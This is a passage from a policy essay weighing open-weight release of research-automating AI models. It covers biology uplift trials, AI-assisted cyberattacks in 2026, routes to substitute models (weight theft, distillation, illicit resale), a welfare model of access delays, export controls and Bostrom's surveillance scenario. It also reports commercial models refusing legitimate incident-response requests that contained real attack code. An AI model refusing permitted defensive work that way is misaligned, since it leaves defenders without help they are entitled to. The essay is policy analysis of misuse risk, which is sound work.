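People with access to the model would also use it to find protective inventions sooner. Suppose that a dangerous technology and the defence against it both arrive at random, at average rates of *a* and *b* per year. The chance that the danger comes first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1 per cent and *b* is 2 per cent, that chance is one in three. If AI speeds up both equally, they arrive sooner but the chance stays the same. If AI speeds up the danger fivefold and the defence only twofold, because the defence needs trials and factories, the chance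 rises to 56 per cent. If it speeds up the danger twofold and the defence fivefold, the chance falls to 17 per cent.

Clymer and colleagues are uncertain whether attack or defence will prove easier across the catastrophes they consider. Governments can influence this balance by paying for defences. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. It has up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

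The most important correction is that the urn may contain no black ball, or none that a holder could find. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it contains one a holder could find, the risk of a holder finding one cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many projects people run.

The table applies these corrections one after another to a million searches in a year. All the inputs are invented.

| Assumption added at each step | Chance of a black ball with no defence ready |
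|---|---|
| Independent searches, each with one chance in a million | 63% |
| The searches cover only 100,000 distinct ideas | 9.5% |
| There is a 10% chance that the urn contains a black ball within reach | 0.95% |
| A defence comes first half the time | 0.5% |
| Holders search where black balls are 100 times as common | 5% |

Deliberate searching removes most of the protection that repetition gave. If a black ball exists, people who have the model and look in the right area are almost certain to find it, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether one exists and whether someone develops a defence first.

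### Whether ideas or execution are scarce

A research project needs an idea and a way to carry it out, and a downloaded model mainly supplies ideas. How much the model speeds up a project depends on how much of the project's time goes to thinking. A model that makes thinking instantaneous speeds up a project tenfold if thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time, but by only 25 per cent if thinking takes up 20 per cent and laboratory work the rest.

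Mathematics is nearly all thinking. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed near any point. The conjecture held that another polynomial map would then reverse it everywhere. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he found it with Fable 5, one of Anthropic's closed models.

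Others could check the answer almost at once. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), and note that other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

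Open release would be most worrying if someone could find and check a weapon entirely on a computer, because they would then need only the model and the hardware to run it. But a weapon has to work in the physical world, and one that is easy to use may still be hard to find. In the "easy nukes" scenario, anyone with the recipe can test it with a battery, some metal and some glass, but finding the recipe might require trying an enormous number of arrangements, unless the researcher could work out the right one from theory.

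Cryptography is closer to weapons research, since a successful search can do direct harm. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). A panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although the panel expects others to improve it. NIST, the agency responsible for those standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

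AI can therefore already discover new attacks, at least where a computer can check the answer. The company that found this attack published it and let experts assess it, and using it would require a powerful quantum computer. A malicious user with an equally capable model could have kept the attack secret. No such user exists yet, because Anthropic has not released the model even to its customers.

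Drug development involves far more waiting. Insilico Medicine used its proprietary AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. On September 9, 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Someone developing a weapon could skip the trials that protect patients but would still need some physical tests, because an untested weapon may well fail.

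All three results came from closed systems. Open models are only months behind, so people who download them may soon be able to repeat the work in mathematics and cryptography, but they would still need a laboratory to repeat any experimental work.

### Novices in the laboratory

Many people who worry about Type-1 technologies expect one to come from biology, and researchers have studied how much AI helps there more carefully than in most other sciences. Their trials use established procedures, so they measure how well AI coaches people and helps with the practical part of making a discovery.

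The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial is a fair guide to how much an equally good open model could have helped its users at the time.

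Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. So few succeeded that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

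Specialists had expected a bigger difference. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates were 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. METR (2026) reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the results.

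They may have lowered them too far. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given bad advice. One task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. Of the 77 participants, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 ended up with a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. At that rate, about 25 would have succeeded if all 60 had had a workable plan.

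That figure probably overstates the benefit, because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, so a new trial could well show a larger benefit.

AI has already helped novices substantially with biology tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices attempted difficult problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for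 recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

In 2025, AI improved novices' knowledge much more than their practical success. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on people's inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. Their warning applies best to known methods, since someone developing a new weapon would also have to work out why an experiment failed when nobody had ever made it work.

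Automated laboratories could remove some of the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the instruments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock its supplies, and deal with a few equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Someone working at home would not have access to such a laboratory unless a company rented one out without checking its customers.

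### Experts and new threats

Skilled people are more likely than novices to make a discovery, but there is less evidence about how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues expect scientists from neighbouring fields to use models to fill gaps in their knowledge, and specialists to gain mainly speed and help with troubleshooting. They cite a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting in which the leading model scored 43.8 per cent and virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 per cent. A good score on written questions does not show that a model could complete an experiment. METR considers trials with teams of experts essential, but expects them to be much harder to run, partly because success is hard to define in research nobody has done before.

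Open models can already contribute to real discoveries when skilled people with a laboratory use them. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used Evo and Evo 2, open models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked. The researchers started from a small, well-known virus, and later work found that Evo 2's successful designs stayed close to known sequences. According to their review, no published study has yet taken the AI design of a new human pathogen through to experimental confirmation.

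OpenAI came closest to testing discovery directly in November 2026. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from its closed model GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the company's account, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). They used a version without safeguards and short, open-ended prompts like those an attacker without specialised knowledge might start with. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

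This result is more reassuring about casual users than about persistent ones. Two experts using short prompts could not test everything a determined person with the model might try over several months. OpenAI published only the experts' overall verdict because the details could draw attention to harmful ideas. An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities and no distinct jump over earlier models.

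OpenAI has also begun to test general research ability, which matters more for unknown technologies. Turner describes one exercise in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. In another, it invents methods for computational biology, which OpenAI scores separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI runs these tests because it thinks open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate.

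### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

A wave of cyberattacks in autumn 2026 gives rough evidence of how malicious people use capable models. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

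According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, and many of the breaches probably involved AI.

Investigators saw known techniques in wider use, whereas they should have seen unfamiliar ones if the attackers had been using models mainly for discovery. Software ought to be one of the easiest fields in which to discover a new weapon, because a computer can often test an attempt within seconds. If attackers have not turned to discovery even in software, people with today's open models are probably further from discovering new weapons in biology or physics.

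The test has weaknesses. Attackers had little need for new methods while old ones still worked, and most presumably wanted money or information. Someone who wanted to destroy civilization and knew of no easy way to do it would have more reason to look for one. Better models can also do more. In September, OpenAI said its closed model GPT-6 Astra could find unknown vulnerabilities in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

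People who look for security flaws in order to report them already use AI on a large scale. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

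Defenders are fixing flaws more slowly than AI finds them, even in software, where a repair may take only a few lines of code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

### What would raise or lower the estimate

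On the evidence of December 2026, someone with an open model is much more likely to apply a known method than to discover a new one. A repeat of the Active Site trial could change this assessment if newer models greatly increased the success rate. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect. Discovery would also look more likely if automated laboratories began working with living cells without any staff, if experts found that a later model no longer struggled to think of new threats, or if criminals used open models to develop kinds of attack that defenders had never seen.

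Heavy use of research models without a disaster would lower the estimate, but perhaps not by much. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a catastrophic technology exists within reach of anyone who has the model. If each project has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, a million harmless projects reduce the probability that it exists from 50 to 27 per cent. If the chance is one in a billion, they reduce it by only 0.025 of a percentage point. Ordinary projects on crops and batteries would reduce it even less.

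Better theory could be more informative. For example, a general proof that no cheap device can release as much energy at once as a nuclear bomb would rule out a whole class of possible black balls. Good defences would reduce the chance that a discovery ends in devastation, though not the chance of the discovery itself.

Laboratory evidence takes a long time to collect. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people full-time for more than a year, during which four new leading models came out. It suggests running such trials about twice a year, so that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model already in use if the results are bad. METR adds that this plan works only for releases that a company can reverse, which rules out open weights.

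## Whether withholding weights would stop the dangerous users

Withholding a model stops only the people who cannot get a comparable ability from another model or by another route. Some dangerous people can find such a substitute much more easily than others. If another company publishes an equally capable model a month later, withholding the first one delays someone planning an attack by a month.

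### Routes to a substitute

A rival's open release is the easiest substitute to obtain, because anyone can download it anonymously and keep it. A state or a capable criminal group might steal a closed model's weights. A developer with enough computing power can copy some of a closed model's ability without seeing its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. People a provider would turn away can buy access from an illicit reseller, as some attackers did in autumn 2026. A government or large company can build its own model.

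| Route | Who could realistically use it | Whether the original developer could still cut them off |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's open release | Anyone able to run the model | No |
| Theft of the weights | States and some criminal groups | No |
| Distillation | Developers able to train a large model | Only before they have collected enough outputs |
| Resold access | Anyone with money and a willing seller | Yes, if the developer notices |
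| Independent development | States and large companies | No |

The "disturbed loner" whom Amodei fears cannot use most of these routes. A loner has no spies and cannot afford to train a large model, which leaves an open release or a reseller. Withholding weights should therefore hinder loners more than it hinders governments. But loners can still get such a model if just one other developer publishes a comparable one, or one thief posts stolen weights online.

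Distillation is hard to police because developers also use it for ordinary purposes. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the companies behind the July 2026 industry letter rejected the charge that Kimi K3 was built on stolen material and asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful copying. A company that keeps its weights private but sells access can still lose part of its lead through distillation.

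### How far open models lag behind

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The institute's internal tests between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, according to Commey. Other surveys from 2026 put the lag at two to five months on other benchmarks, so the recent estimates are all under a year.

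Some writers measure the gap in performance instead of time. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the strongest open models about 15 per cent behind closed ones. According to R Street's *Model Panic*, which opposes restrictions on open models, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. Such figures are hard to convert into months. Models one point apart on a benchmark that most models nearly solve may differ greatly on harder work.

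None of these figures measures how well a model carries out research from start to finish. The institute's main evidence is a set of 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. It also ran a few longer exercises on practice networks, which it considers weaker evidence. An open model could be four months behind at finding software flaws and a year behind at designing experiments, or the reverse.

A cheaper model also lets a holder run more searches for the same money. Commey reports the institute's estimates that, at advertised prices, one long exercise on a practice network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, someone could make about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek's model. The attempts would not be equally good, but someone searching for a rare result might prefer the larger number.

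The lag between closed and open models measures how long closed developers together keep an ability out of public hands. A single open developer that withheld its next model would usually cause a shorter delay, because other open developers are close behind. Suppose five of them would each match the model at a random time, independently of the others, after an average of a year. The first match would then come after an average of 2.4 months.

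### What a few months would buy

Suppose a closed laboratory builds a research-automating model in January and open developers match it in July. Until then, the laboratory and its chosen partners have the only copies. If the model doubles the speed of defensive research, they can do a year's work in those six months, and at ten times the speed they can do five years' work. They might have designs for better vaccines, sensors and air filters by July, though factories would still have to make them.

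The gap in ability between open and closed models could widen even if the lag stayed at six months. With that lag, open models are half as capable as closed ones if closed models double in ability every six months, but only an eighth as capable if automated research shortens the doubling time to two months. Kokotajlo's forecast, in which superintelligent systems catch terrorists who use an open model, relies on a lead of this kind.

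A Type-1 technology comes within dangerous users' reach once an open model is good enough to find it, however good closed models are by then. A larger lead for closed models helps only if defenders use it to prepare for the right sort of threat. A laboratory that spent a six-month lead improving its next product would benefit commercially but make no one else safer.

The lag between closed and open models might also change. Closed laboratories could lengthen it by using their automated researchers to build better models. But open developers could automate their own research a few months later, and distil each new closed model once its owner sold access to it. A laboratory could prevent most distillation by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would lose revenue, and outside scientists would lose a tool for building defences.

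### Who waits longest

Withholding weights does little good if it mainly delays defenders. Commey's welfare model compares the delays for three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunistic adversaries become more numerous as access gets cheaper and easier. Distributed defenders are the many separate organizations and software maintainers who could use the model for protection.

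The developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish with safeguards, or publish with minimal restrictions. If it keeps control, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random time. With an acquisition rate of λ per year, a group's chance of having a substitute by year *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and its average wait is 1/λ. Commey's baseline rates, which are illustrative and not measured, are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

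When someone has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates at which those routes succeed add up. If each of five routes would take five years on average, each has a rate of 0.2 per year. Together they have a rate of 1 per year, so the average wait until the first one succeeds is one year. Closing one route lowers the total rate to 0.8 and lengthens the average wait by only three months. A developer that withholds its weights but leaves the other routes open may delay that person by about three months.

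Commey then adds up the years of access each group gets under restriction, giving later years less weight. The total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, compared with 2.86 for a group with access from the start. Because the total always rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster.

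Commey estimates what release adds for a group by multiplying the model's usefulness to that group, *q*, by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. After *t* years this comes to *q*e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. At the baseline rates, adversaries have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, release helps defenders more. But opportunistic adversaries may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, in which case release gives them nearly the model's full benefit.

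In one of Commey's boundary cases, release helps adversaries more than defenders because the model is much more useful to adversaries. Suppose adversaries find a substitute after an average of six months and defenders after two years. After one year, the chance of still having no substitute is about 14 per cent for adversaries and 61 per cent for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds about four and a half times as much for defenders as for adversaries. If it is five times as useful to adversaries, release adds 0.68 units for them and 0.61 for defenders. Biology could resemble this case if a model made pathogens much easier to design without speeding up vaccine manufacturing.

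Defenders sometimes wait longer than attackers. During its security breach, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to analyse. It turned to GLM-5.2 because the commercial models it tried first refused requests containing real attack code. This is one incident, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. A provider could also solve the problem without publishing the weights, by giving known incident responders emergency access or a private copy.

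A head start for selected defenders works only if they finish deploying a protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's baseline, deployment takes about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If deployment takes two years on average and adversaries need three months, the success rate falls to 11 per cent, and even an unlimited head start would not noticeably raise it. Biological defences that take years to produce are closer to the second case.

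### When release does better than control

Commey also derives a threshold from a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to adversaries' ability. The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the less harm restriction prevents. If release has enough other benefits, it does better than controlled access once adversaries find substitutes faster than the threshold rate.

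The threshold rate is ρ(1 − *g*)/*g*, where ρ is the discount rate and *g* is the net value of everything else about release divided by the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. The net value is the benefit of release, including help for defenders and ordinary users, minus the harm from opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. The table uses Commey's discount rate.

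| Other net benefits of release, as a share of the harm by sophisticated adversaries | Release does better if their average wait for a substitute is under |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 years |
| 20% | 8.6 months |
| 5% | 1.8 months |
| Zero or less | No wait is short enough |

If adversaries waited an average of five and a half months, the middle of the institute's range, release would need other net benefits worth about 14 per cent of the harm. This comparison is rough because, as Commey warns, the lag between models is not the same as the time an actor needs to find and use a substitute.

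Commey's full comparison of policies uses a formula in which a large gap between attackers and defenders causes disproportionate harm. It covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of misuse and the benefits of access. Each policy was best for some combinations.

| Policy | Share won with the main ranges | Share won with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
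| Defenders first, then publication | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares depend on which values Commey included, and they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Narrower ranges reduce the share for controlled access to 7.7 per cent. The 43.6 per cent for safeguarded release also depends on the assumption that safeguards deter 30 to 85 per cent of opportunistic misuse. That range may be too high for a widely shared model, because one skilled user can remove the safeguards and post the altered copy for everyone else.

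Opportunistic misuse affects the results more than the speed of substitution does. Controlled access wins 25.3 per cent of the combinations in the slowest quarter of adversaries' substitution rates and 12.9 per cent in the fastest. It wins 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the highest. Most of the apocalyptic residual presumably belongs in the opportunistic group, since few people who want to destroy civilization have the resources of an intelligence agency. A foreign government's ability to find a substitute easily is therefore weak evidence that these people could find one.

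### When the loss is a catastrophe

Commey's model includes a one-time loss for harms that arise because a release is permanent, but whoever uses the model has to supply the size of that loss. The model therefore can't determine how much weight to give a black ball. If the loss is large enough to outweigh all the benefits, *g* is negative and controlled access does better at every substitution rate.

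Suppose that release would do as much good as saving 100,000 lives, leaving aside its effects on sophisticated adversaries and on the risk of catastrophe. At Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths, a 1 in 12,000 increase in the probability of catastrophe would cancel that benefit. If release increased the probability by more than that, withholding the weights would be better on this calculation, even if every hostile government already had an equally good system.

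Commey keeps this loss constant however quickly substitutes spread. That is reasonable if the substitute is a copy that a spy agency keeps to itself, since loners cannot use it, but wrong if a rival releases its own model openly, since that creates the same danger whether or not the first developer publishes. Suppose a rival has a 90 per cent chance of soon publishing an equally capable model. Apart from the value of the delay, withholding can then prevent only a tenth of the risk, so the total risk would have to be 1 in 1,200 to justify the same sacrifice.

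The risk of a catastrophe is therefore a much stronger argument for restricting everyone who could publish a comparable model than for having one developer withhold its weights.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States tried a unilateral restriction in June 2026, though on hosted models rather than published weights. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

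The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to an article in Lawfare. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised its own model as free of the risk of export controls. The article presents all three announcements as responses to the American order. The order may explain their timing and advertising, but Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so a substitute was coming even without the order.

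The department later reversed its decision, but by then the order had interrupted the work of legitimate customers everywhere, while anyone satisfied with GLM-5.2 could keep working. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who expected the episode to make much of the world more likely to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American ones. If he is right, a restriction meant to keep dangerous abilities under American control may have moved some users to models that nobody controls.

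### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for front-end coding, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service immediately and published the weights eleven days later.

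Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 accelerators, the chips that run large AI models, so someone acting alone would have to rent computers or wait for a smaller version. This is a real obstacle, but it depends on the price of hardware, not on whether the model is withheld. It also hinders a small hospital as much as a criminal, and it hardly hinders a government.

Amodei noted in his statement for Anthropic that some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. He pointed out that such a ban would miss most attackers. It could also delay defenders. If it halved the defenders' rate of finding substitutes in Commey's model, from 0.70 to 0.35, their average wait would double to 2.9 years, while adversaries would still wait about one year. A ban might protect companies from hidden flaws in foreign models, but it would do almost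 nothing to stop a holder from discovering a Type-1 technology.

A rule against American companies publishing their own weights would at least apply at release, after which a model cannot be recalled. But Hedlin observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin concludes that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. Many businesses might prefer safer models, but somebody looking for a weapon would choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

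### China's undecided policy

Because so many of the leading open developers are Chinese, China's government could do more than the US government to remove this substitute. In the earlier example, five developers would each match a withheld model after an average of a year. If four of them are in China and their government stops them from publishing, the average wait for an open substitute rises from 2.4 months to a year.

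The Chinese government has not decided whether to restrict open-weight releases. The day after Moonshot's announcement, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source but also called for stronger safeguards against loss of control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads the speech as evidence of an unresolved tension between development and security. Webster infers that officials did not consider the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptably risky, since they could have stopped them.

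China gains a good deal from open models, which spread its technology abroad, attract investors and undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this openness, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to change the policy. An American and British government assessment rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind, which may be why officials have not acted yet.

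CNAS cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a bar on public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think officials are converging on three tiers. Companies could release basic models freely, the government would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, also expects that the most powerful Chinese models will not remain freely downloadable.

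On October 16, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The public comment period closed on November 15. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

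So far the Chinese government has let companies keep releasing open models. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new registration process within days and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is allowing the releases while making clear that it can stop them.

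The draft is also poorly suited to preventing dangerous discoveries. It would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the ban would cover AI agents that serve national defence and core government affairs. These rules protect state secrets. The Commerce Ministry also wants to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that autonomously write malicious software. But a model that learned chemistry from public papers might easily pass the rules, even if it was excellent at research.

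AsiaOne reports that in September the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. An agreement between them on releases would be far more effective than either country's restrictions alone, since neither would have to worry that the other's companies would supply a substitute. It would still have to cover developers elsewhere as they caught up.

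### What export controls can reach

Export controls work badly on a file that is already public. The American government acknowledged this in a 2025 rule on exporting model weights, which exempted any model that its developer had published. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. Before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, a gap they think China exploits.

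Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to get around limits on importing the chips. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

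A delay of that size would be about as long as the whole measured lag between open and closed models. It would slow dangerous models without anyone having to identify them in advance, but it would also slow models that defenders need, and it would not affect weights that Chinese companies have already trained. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves their country about two years behind the United States. If open models are only months behind in ability, their developers have found ways to make up much of that deficit.

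China can also look for substitutes for the chips. Cheung and Wang point out that Chinese chipmakers can design their hardware around open models. American policy may also change. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and says a middle path is more likely than either.

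Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as Kimi K3, one is the data centre, because most people who download the weights will have to rent the machines to run them. A government could require data centre owners to check who rents 64 accelerators and what they run on them. This check would lose its value once a much smaller model could do the same research on a home computer.

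## How much surveillance each choice requires

Allowing people to hold research-automating models and forbidding it both seem to require surveillance. If holding them is allowed and one holder discovers a Type-1 technology, the police would have to watch everyone who might use that technology. Enforcing a ban would require making sure that no developer publishes the weights and that nobody keeps a copy.

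The amount of surveillance required depends heavily on when it starts. Before any release, inspectors would have to monitor perhaps a few dozen organizations able to train a leading model. After a release, they would have to monitor every computer that might hold a copy, which could mean millions. Once a simple recipe for mass destruction is public, they would have to monitor everyone, or about eight billion people.

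### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom argues that only preventive policing could deal with the last of these situations. Threats of punishment do not deter everyone, and nobody can confiscate ingredients that are in every home, so the police would have to intercept people as they began to prepare an attack.

Bostrom illustrates this with an imagined system called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.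 Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways a government could use it.

In a milder version, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. The list would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose the apocalyptic residual is 8,000 people, and a screening test identifies 99 per cent of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. The list would contain about eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require a test that wrongly flags no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

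### What 140 dollars a person would buy

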